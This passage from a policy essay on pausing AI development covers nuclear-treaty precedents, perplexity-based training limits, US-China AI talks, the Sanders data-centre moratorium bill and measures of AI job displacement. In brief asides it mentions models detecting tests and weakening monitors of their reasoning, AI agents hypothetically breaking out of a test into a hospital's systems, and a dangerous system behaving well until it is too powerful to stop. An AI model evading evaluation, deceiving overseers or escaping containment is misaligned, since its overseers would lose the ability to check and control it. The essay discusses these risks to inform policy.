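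The two-player game leaves this problem out because its countries start out equal. A country that is ahead wants to see inspections working before it gives anything up, while a country that is behind suspects that the inspectors are there to keep it behind. Countries negotiating an AI treaty would have the same argument over which step comes first, with China, like the Soviet Union before it, as the country behind.

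The Non-Proliferation Treaty required less, since it let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons if they promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and got access to peaceful nuclear technology in return.

The treaty has done better than most people expected at its main aim, limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty. American alliances also helped, since West Germany and Japan had less need of a bomb while the United States promised to defend them.

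Several countries pursued nuclear weapons despite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. Iraq signed but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. North Korea signed but announced its withdrawal in 2003, which the treaty allows on three months' notice, and tested a bomb in 2006.

The reward for restraint can also help a country cheat. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI treaty that rewarded its members with advanced chips, as Belfield's plan would, might carry the same risk, because a government could use the chips for hospital software at first and later switch them to AI work that the treaty prohibits.

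For a long time, the five nuclear powers did not keep their side of the bargain. The world had roughly 40,000 warheads when the treaty opened for signature and about 70,000 in 1986. The number has since fallen to around 12,000, but the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Countries without frontier AI have good reason to remember this if the United States and China ask them not to develop it.

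The arms-control treaties of the Cold War are a closer precedent for an agreement between the two leaders themselves. Under a 1987 treaty, the superpowers destroyed nearly 2,700 medium-range missiles, and each let the other's inspectors live outside one of its missile factories. The United States left a 1972 treaty on missile defence in 2002, and left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Each treaty lasted about thirty years, which might be long enough for AI, since the halt Scher and colleagues propose is meant to last decades.

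### The nuclear freeze as a model for campaigners

The nuclear freeze movement, which Lovely presents to AI campaigners as an example, began in 1980, when Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, published a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She had noticed that most people avoided campaigns against a single weapon, which involved technical arguments and asked only one side to give something up.

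Activists in western Massachusetts put the idea on the ballot that year and won 59% of the vote, in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Similar proposals then passed almost everywhere they were put to a vote, on ballots that covered about a third of the American electorate. In June 1982, around a million people marched to Central Park in New York. Lovely stresses how mixed the coalition was. Unions and pacifists worked alongside retired admirals and people who mainly wanted to balance the budget, and the Catholic bishops gave the campaign moral weight.

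The nuclear freeze movement did not win a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one, and American missiles began arriving in Europe that autumn. Reagan then won re-election in a landslide against a Democrat who supported the freeze. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a missile treaty in 1987, but historians disagree about how much credit belongs to the marchers and how much to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted a deal.

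Lovely is right that the movement's great strength was asking both sides to stop, because its slogan already answered the objection that the other side would pull ahead. "Freeze AI if China does" might answer it too, unlike "Stop AI." But seven years passed between Forsberg's call and a treaty on one class of missiles, and AI campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years can't count on having that long.

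Reagan objected that a nuclear freeze would lock in Soviet advantages, particularly in Europe. An AI freeze in 2026 would lock in an American lead, so most of the resistance on this ground should come from China. That might make a freeze more popular with American voters, but it would be harder to negotiate with China.

### An agency, a treaty or a threat

OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The nuclear agency began in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology, and countries accepted its inspectors partly to get reactors and fuel. An AI agency would need to offer something comparable, perhaps computing time or access to the best models.

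The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect but not punish. It reports violations to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a response. The veto already complicates cases such as Iran's. An AI agency would most need to inspect the United States and China, and each could veto any action against itself. Bernard Baruch recognized this problem in 1946, and nobody has solved it.

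A treaty such as Scher and colleagues' draft would rely on the simpler threat that if one country cheats, the other will start building again. That threat is weak if a few months' head start decides the race, because the honest country couldn't catch up. The treaty therefore depends heavily on how early inspectors or spies notice a violation.

Other strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe an AI version of nuclear deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction". They expect rivals to respond to a bid for dominance first with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. They think this kind of deterrence more or less exists already, and want governments to make it stable by explaining in advance what would provoke an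 attack and by building data centres away from cities.

In the game, the threat lowers the score for building alone. At 8% danger, it only has to lower that score by 2 points, so even an unreliable threat might be enough. It also has the advantage of not requiring inspectors, a signed agreement or trust, which are all scarce between governments.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to miss. A government using sabotage would have to act before its rival succeeded, relying on whatever its spies could learn about the rival's progress. Satellites would not detect the decisive advance if it were a better algorithm. The government might start a war over an ordinary product if it attacked too soon, and would lose if it waited too long.

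Past sabotage has delayed nuclear programmes more often than it has ended them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret effort. A computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran went on to install many more. Attacks can also hinder inspection, as they have in Iran. Governments that want both sabotage and a treaty may lose the treaty if they use sabotage.

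### Companies that want a common limit

AI companies began to propose limits of their own in 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed to pace automated AI development, according to Lifland and colleagues. Amodei (2026) then proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

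Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He adds that pacing does not mean halting training. He also says some agreements between companies are legally difficult without the government's help, presumably because competition law forbids rivals from restricting output together. He says the least about the global step, which he wants "to the extent this is possible".

Pachocki's proposal is more specific, because it comes with a number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability, p, to each token that actually comes next. Over N tokens,

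log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better prediction. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. If he uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, a model with such a score typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one half.

He admits he doesn't know what the new abilities will be. He also expects existing methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well, and models to detect tests more often. The milestone he wants developers to reach before crossing a common limit might therefore be developing a successor to the monitors that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

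Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on perplexity does not loosen as pre-training becomes more efficient, because a better model has lower perplexity however little compute it used. Developers can also watch perplexity fall during training and stop when it reaches the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits.

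However, scores from different companies are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score. For example, two models might predict a 1,000-word article equally well, so that the sum in the formula is −900 for both. If one divides the article into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, they score 0.69 and 0.50. Under a limit of 0.68, the first model would be legal and the second would be far past the limit, though they are equally good. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct this, but companies would still need a shared test text that none of them had used in training.

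Mowshowitz's more damaging objection is that perplexity measures only pre-training. By OpenAI's own figures, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed all of that progress. Pachocki does say that the limits should also use "other measurements", and they may have to rely largely on those.

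OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed on 30 November, accepts that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also says countries have a growing security interest in developing the most capable systems. A company that keeps to a voluntary limit will face pressure from its own government, as well as from its competitors, to develop more capable systems.

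In September 2025 more than 200 prominent signatories, including an OpenAI co-founder and Anthropic's chief information security officer, used the opening of the UN General Assembly to ask governments for binding "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. The Assembly had voted the month before to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue, but neither can inspect a data centre or forbid a training run.

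### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the Chinese and US governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists this agreement as its seventh item and contains no limit on AI.

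*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House version is nearly identical but calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name does not mean that the two countries were negotiating over the kind of superintelligence that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

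China has since called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But a week after Xi's visit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He has also said he is reluctant to add guardrails.

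His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the dialogue more warmly on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He planned to pursue this further when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that his plan does not commit either country to slow down.

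An incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's AI agents broke out of a test and into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the breach was an accident, not an attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, nine years before the superpowers first agreed to limit their missiles.

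Each side also suspects the other's motives. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators said before the summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and that tighter American controls would only push Chinese firms to become self-sufficient. Some American officials think China wants talks to catch up.

The United States is well ahead of China in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2025 that about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer capacity was in the United States and 15% was in China, a ratio of about five to one. The estimate is old for this field and is based on a sample of known machines, but it is still the most useful one for comparing the two countries as a whole.

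If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a country with a fifth of the leader's computing power would need about a year and a half of research to match what the leader can train today. That is about as much time as Amodei hopes to gain. The real lead is probably shorter, because Chinese companies can learn from American models and concentrate their chips on a few projects. The United States could therefore pause briefly on its own without losing its lead, and use that time to test whether China would join a longer pause. But the lead shrinks while America waits, which gives Beijing less reason to accept a freeze that leaves China in second place.

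## A pause that ends only when workers are protected

The best-known bill that ties a pause to worker protection would halt the building of data centres, not the use of AI. Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March as S. 4214. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' version (2026), which has the same operative clauses, in June.

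Neither chamber is likely to pass the bill, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press story. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists 15 House sponsors, all Democrats. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna were the only potential Democratic presidential candidates who had expressed support for a data-centre pause, "to varying degrees". Khanna had declined to back this bill in April.

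### What would stop and what would carry on

Under the bill, a site is an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts, whatever its purpose, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either cools its electronics with liquid or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Connected sites under common control count as one, so a company could not avoid the definition by dividing a campus into small plots.

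The "at scale" wording matters because 20 megawatts would run roughly 14,000 H100 chips. Using a fast low-precision format, those chips could in about nine days perform the 10²⁵ operations that define "advanced" AI in the Sanders and Casar bill. But the equipment test also covers machines that have little to do with replacing workers. Frontier, the US government's supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, has liquid cooling and draws more than 20 megawatts, and much of its work is ordinary science. The bill has no exemption for research, hospitals or the government itself.

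From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue "the construction or upgrading" of an AI data centre. The bill does not define upgrading, but its definition of a data centre includes the equipment and server racks, so installing newer chips would probably count. Blocking newer chips could be the most restrictive part of the bill, because AI chips become obsolete within a few years.

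Under the bill, companies could keep using existing data centres to train and sell new models. At the rate of progress Scher and colleagues assume, in two years the same chips could train a model that would need nine times as much computing today. The sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026), overstates the bill's effect by calling it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

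Employers could also keep replacing staff with existing models. The pause might save some jobs indirectly by raising the price of computing, since demand would keep growing while supply stayed nearly fixed. But if software does a claims clerk's work for $5 an hour and the clerk costs an insurer $30, the software's price would have to rise sixfold before the insurer had a financial reason to keep the clerk.

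Enforcement looks weak for such a drastic measure. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine or prison term for building anyway. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) points out that data centres typically don't need federal permits, so the threat of losing them may not deter many companies. The government would presumably need a court order to stop construction.

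### The laws that must come first

The pause would last until Congress passed one or more laws that "ensure" a list of results. Congress would have a good deal of freedom to decide how to achieve them.

| What the laws must ensure | A law Congress might pass | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Federal approval of AI products before release | A licensing system | An approved product replaces staff |
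| Policies to prevent job displacement due to AI | A tax on companies that replace staff with AI | Companies pay the tax and dismiss the staff |
| A share of AI companies' wealth for the American people | A fund that pays every citizen $100 a year | A dismissed clerk gets $100 |
| New data centres that do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies, and that create union jobs | Rules on power supply, finance and hiring | Electricians gain work while clerks lose it |
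| Local power to approve or reject each data centre | Compulsory local votes | Voters reject most sites after the pause has ended |

The condition for ending the pause is that Congress pass laws, which it could do before any worker had received a payment. The bill focuses on preventing displacement and does not mention unemployment pay, wage insurance or any other form of income replacement. Someone who had already lost a job to AI would have no particular claim under it.

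Preventing displacement and sharing the wealth may also conflict. Much of the profit that companies expect from AI comes from doing the same work with fewer people, so a law that prevented job cuts would leave less to share. In Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI Doomsday Scenario That Worries Top Experts*, Sanders suggests a way to combine the two, a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. He says some unions have begun to negotiate for workers to benefit when AI makes them more productive. An employer moving from a 40-hour week would get the same output for the same pay if AI raised hourly output by a quarter.

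The bill also requires the new laws to expressly end the pause. If Congress passed everything on the list but left out that provision, the pause would continue. The requirement spares judges from deciding whether AI threatens "the future of humanity" and gives builders a definite date for the end of the pause. But no Congress can bind its successors, so a later one could pass the provision by itself, which makes the list of conditions more a political promise than a legal constraint.

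### The ban on exports

The bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or deploying AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. Sanders's office says this would stop countries from racing to be the first to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or build an AI that destroys the planet.

The export ban would start at once, when probably no country, including the United States, had such laws. Britain and Japan would lose access along with China. American chip designers could sell only for repairs and small-scale uses, not for new AI data centres at home or abroad. The export ban would also outlast the pause, because it has no end date and would apply to each country until that country passed comparable laws.

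This addresses the objection that a pause in one country just moves the work elsewhere, at least while other countries depend on American chips. China and America's allies would have strong reason to build up their own chip industries. Before a country's hospitals could buy the chips for a large AI system, its parliament would also have to accept American terms on matters well outside AI safety, such as union labour and local votes on construction.

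### Pauses already in force

States and towns have moved faster than Congress. Hunter reports that researchers at a University of Virginia laboratory had reviewed more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states by early November. Local governments passed 73 of these in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, but the laboratory found only 28 from September. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gives a higher total that includes permanent bans.

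Voters seem to favour tighter control of data centres. They chose it in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres decided in 2026 up to the day after the November elections, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Campaigners and councils were mostly worried about electricity, water, noise and land.

New York became the first state with a data center moratorium on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. Izaguirre (2026) reported for the Associated Press that day, in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*, that the pause would last up to a year. But the law firm Davis Polk told clients in *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) that the order runs until a state department finishes an environmental review, and called the wait indefinite. State legislators had already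 passed a stricter bill, but Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* that it had still not reached Hochul at the start of December.

Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed what would have been the first statewide pause on data centers. Reuters' *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026) reports that she objected because it would disrupt jobs at a project already under way. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) gives the moratorium's terms.

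| Pause | Data centres covered | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal bill (in committee) | AI at scale, or over 20 MW with certain equipment | Laws that meet the conditions and expressly end the pause |
| New York order (in force) | 50 MW or more, with exemptions for research, education and medicine | A finished environmental review |
| New York bill (unsigned) | 20 MW or more | One year |
| Maine bill (vetoed) | Over 20 MW | November 2027 |
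| Local moratoriums (in force) | Varies | Usually one year, though councils may extend it |

Only the federal bill makes protection from AI job losses a condition for ending its pause. New York's order covers wages, local hiring and apprenticeships, but these would benefit people who build and run data centres. The state and local pauses are much easier to end than the federal one, because an official can tell whether a year has passed or a department has published its review.

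Local data center bans have also done little to slow the industry. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts expected to open in 2027. Many of the towns that passed bans probably had no project to stop.

### Who would halt AI until incomes are replaced

Calls to halt AI until displaced workers have a replacement income are hard to find, and there may be no explicit one from a prominent union, candidate, economist or official. Several people come close, but they either want a halt for another reason or want replacement income without a halt.

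In his speeches and articles, Sanders has come closest to calling for such a pause. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, published by his office, he asks, "How can we rush forward when AI could displace tens of millions of workers?" In another text his office published, he asks how people will survive if they have no income. Together, the questions imply that AI should wait until there is an answer, but his bill, as introduced, does not require one.

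Reich cited the lack of support for workers as one reason to stop AI, but named no payment that would change his mind. In September, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a pause. Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026) shows that his reason was the risk of catastrophe. He also wants public ownership of AI and a tax on AI companies' stock, according to the Washington Examiner's *El Sayed cites Anthropic researchers’ existential warning in call for AI pause*, but these demands are separate from his call for a pause.

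In April, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in New York, proposed an "AI dividend" that would not require a pause in AI development. The payment "kicks in if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), and Bores calls it an insurance policy. Action Network's *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, a petition, criticizes AI's builders for saying a basic income will be necessary "and then do nothing to make it happen". It asks people with money to pledge some of it.

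### Why workers might want the condition first

The best argument for making payment to workers a condition of ending the pause is that workers have the most bargaining power before AI replaces them. Suppose a thousand claims clerks can cost their employer $1 million a day by striking. Once software handles nine-tenths of the claims, the same strike costs about $100,000 a day, and the employer can wait much longer. The clerks would get a better settlement by negotiating before the software arrived, even if nobody lost a job for another two years.

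The same reasoning applies to politics. A company that needs permission to build data centres has a reason to support a welfare law if the permission is tied to the law. Once the data centres are running, it can spend its profits opposing the tax that pays for the law. Bores thinks it will be too late to legislate once many people have lost their jobs and wealth has become concentrated. People's World's *Is AI’s brave new world unsafe for workers and humanity?* quotes Krueger, a critic of AI, on the same point: "labor doesn't just give you money, it gives you power".

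Workers also have reason to distrust promises of later help. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to support workers who lost their jobs to lower tariffs. The tariff cuts went ahead, but the rules for claiming were so strict that the government approved no workers' petition until 1969. Later Congresses made the programme more generous, then let it lapse for new applicants in 2022. If the tariff cuts had been delayed until the first payment, the government would probably have rewritten the rules sooner.

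Hickel (2026), an economic anthropologist, objects to a basic income because workers would lose "what little leverage we have" and live on payments they did not control. He wants collective ownership of AI instead. His objection also applies to a pause that ends when a payment begins, whether or not one favors collective ownership. The workers would give up their leverage that day, and a later Congress could cut the payment. They would be safer asking for something harder to take back, such as company shares held in a trust or money paid into a fund in advance.

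### Objections to the condition

"Workers are protected" is a poor condition for ending a pause because Congress would still have to decide whether to protect only people who have already lost their jobs or everyone who might, and whether a payment covering half of someone's old wage is enough. Supporters could improve on S. 4214 by choosing a measurable condition, such as a fund holding a stated sum or an agency having paid its first ten thousand claims on time. Either would be easier to check than whether policies "prevent" displacement, though the sum would be somewhat arbitrary.

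The condition also lets anyone who can block a welfare law prolong the pause. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Suppose the pause is in force, and 40 senators want data centres and a welfare law, 45 want data centres without one, and 15 want no data centres. The 40 need 20 of the 45 to join them. If 26 of the 45 hold out for an unconditional end to the pause, they and the 15 have the 41 votes needed to block the law. The pause then continues and displaced workers get no payments, even though 26 of those 41 senators want the pause to end.

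A Congress that could pass the moratorium could probably pass the worker protections directly, and would not need the moratorium to pressure it into acting. The sponsors might reply that the pause is aimed at the companies, which would start lobbying for the protections instead of against them. That might work, but the companies could just as well spend the money on electing people who would repeal the pause.

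Delay would harm people who have no part in the bargain. Patients might wait longer for treatments that AI could help to find, and computing would become more expensive for everyone who uses it. Construction workers would lose out first, as Governor Mills argued in Maine. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* describes a construction worker who felt torn between wanting data-centre jobs and worrying about what he was building. Mallory McMorrow, another candidate in the Michigan race, told him about her plans for regulation. She dismisses a moratorium as "wholly irresponsible" in a global arms race.

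The arms-race objection is weaker against a pause meant to protect jobs than against one meant to prevent a catastrophe. But the bill would stop data centres that an American government might want for defence, as well as those running AI that replaces clerks. A condition on laying off staff, or on using AI in particular jobs, would fit the problem better than a condition on building data centres.

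### What dockworkers won

Unions have occasionally made employers pay before bringing in machines. In 1960, when container shipping was just beginning, dockworkers on the American West Coast signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. It let employers use new machinery and drop rules that kept extra men on each job. In return, employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed weekly pay, and promised not to lay off any fully registered dockworker because of the changes.

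This is close to what a condition about income replacement would require, and it worked fairly well for the men it covered, who kept an income while the number of jobs shrank, mostly through retirement. But the guarantee didn't cover casual and partly registered workers, and the agreement did nothing for young people who might have wanted dock work later.

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have preferred to restrict automation. They went on strike for three days in October 2024, and their contract, which runs until 2030, bars fully automated equipment. Employers may introduce partly automated cranes only on terms that protect dockworkers' jobs. The Culinary Union, which represents hotel workers in Las Vegas, won weaker protections in 2023. Its members get advance notice of new technology and, if it eliminates their jobs, severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service.

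These agreements avoid several of the problems with S. 4214. The parties can count cranes and years of service, the contract has an end date, and an employer that wants the machine knows whom to pay. The unions also had leverage, because a port strike stops trade within hours and nobody can move a harbour abroad. Most of the clerks whom AI might replace have neither advantage, since only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union and an insurer can send claims to another country. They might need a law to get what the dockers got from a contract, which is the best reason for Congress to be involved.

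### Using unrest to win a ban

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), two philosophers at the University of Oslo, would use workers' losses to seek a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research, because they fear it could end humanity. They start from a proposal by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that the safety movement should let AI accidents happen and use the alarm to win a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this is ethical. They add that a dangerous system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop, so there might be no accident in time to help win a ban.

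Mass unemployment, they argue, is more likely to come in time and harder for companies to dismiss as a glitch. Investors want to see products sell before they pay for more powerful models, so the job losses should come before the catastrophe. If AI replaced workers quickly, many would see no point in retraining for jobs that it might take next. Their anger could unite unions across borders, and small businesses that also stood to lose, behind a ban on frontier research.

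The plan depends on workers being displaced quickly. If displacement is gradual, new jobs appear, governments make small concessions, and people blame themselves for not keeping up. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." They therefore say that in the short run it might make sense to speed up automation and oppose measures that soften it, including labour protections and a basic income.

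They raise most of the obvious objections themselves. Hurting people to prevent an uncertain disaster may be wrong, though they reply that society already lets firms replace workers with machines. Sudden unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, or leave skilled and angry people willing to misuse AI. Nobody would trust a safety movement that had encouraged the layoffs, so one group would have to promote automation while another befriended the unions. They also admit that the plan, which they have published, might fail if it became known.

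Another weakness is the assumption that displaced workers would demand a ban on research. When shipping containers threatened their jobs, dockworkers fought for money, job guarantees and limits on machines in their own ports, not for an end to container engineering. A clerk replaced by an existing model would gain little from a freeze on better ones, and would probably prefer to have the lost wage restored.

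Sterri and Skjelbred are more persuasive on why slowing deployment may not last. If companies kept improving their models while they waited for permission to sell them, the models would all reach workplaces at once when the ban ended, and unemployment would be worse than if automation had been gradual. S. 4214 poses a milder form of this risk, because research would continue in existing data centres while builders waited to start new ones. A worker-protection law would have to prepare for more layoffs than Congress expected when the pause began.

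Their paper also shows a conflict between the two demands on AI. Campaigners who want displaced workers to have an income are trying to remove the hardship that Sterri and Skjelbred hope will lead to a ban. If a pause ended with generous payments, many of the workers who had supported it to protect their wages would have no further reason to oppose superintelligence, and people who fear it for other reasons would need new allies.

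## How many jobs AI has displaced, and how this is measured

A law that makes worker protection a condition for building data centres has to define which workers count as displaced. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the term for people who lost a job because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position, but it doesn't record whether a machine took over the work. Estimates of how many Americans have lost jobs to AI since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 range from almost none to about five million, mostly because researchers count different things.

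### What employers and workers report

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 112,713 cuts in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). By the end of November, the 2026 total was 142,393, about a fifth of all announced cuts, according to a summary of the figures by the Chinese financial site 中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The total since 2023 was 214,218.

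Job cuts for all reasons fell over the same period. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 692,510 in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier. But more than half of that fall came from government, which had cut nearly 300,000 jobs in the same months of 2025, so the fall is weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs.

This count depends on the reasons employers choose to give, which is a weakness. An executive whose sales are falling may tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient, while another may not mention AI to avoid angering remaining staff. The count also includes some cuts that are years away. The November total for AI was 20,992, more than 16 times October's. That month, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Announced cuts in Ohio, its home state, were 15,790, up from 1,380 a year before,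 so the company's long-term plan probably explains much of the jump in the AI total.

There may still be a real change behind it. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record.

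The count also leaves out most layoffs, because small employers rarely announce them. American employers lay off or fire more than 1.5 million people in a typical month, so the cuts blamed on AI in 2026 come to less than 1% of the total.

A survey of workers gives a much larger number. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. In a workforce of roughly 160 million, that would be nearly five million people, more than twenty times Challenger's count. Sampling error alone could lower the estimate to three million or raise it to six million, and workers may be wrong about why they lost a job. About 6% said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion, gains that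 layoff counts miss.

Surveys of firms can detect jobs that an employer never advertised. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues published one in early 2026 covering almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. But few executives can know how many people they would have hired without AI, and surveys can't include firms that have closed.

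### Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs

Economists can avoid relying on opinion by comparing employment in occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Exposure means how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues built a widely used exposure score from a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. A task scores 1 if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, ½ if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. If a model could at least halve the time for four of a claims clerk's ten tasks by itself and for two more with extra software, the occupation scores (4 + 2 × ½) / 10, or 0.5. The score doesn't show whether AI will replace the clerk or make the clerk more valuable.

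Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, applied this score to records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and compared workers of similar ages.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore employ about 19% fewer young people than if they had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by about 10%. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United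 States and Britain.

The gap is growing, though more slowly than the headlines suggest. The first version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) reported a 13% decline, and the November 2025 version reported 16%. Both versions adjusted for shocks to individual firms. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues now use a simpler method, which gives a gap of 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

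The gap arose because employers hired fewer young workers, not because they laid more off. After 2022 young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Most of the people affected never held these jobs, and they may not know that AI was involved.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also sorted occupations by how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly handed whole tasks to the model, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly used it for help. This is the study's best evidence that AI caused some of the decline, since high interest rates or poor schooling probably would not produce that pattern. The researchers describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused.

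### From a percentage to a number of jobs

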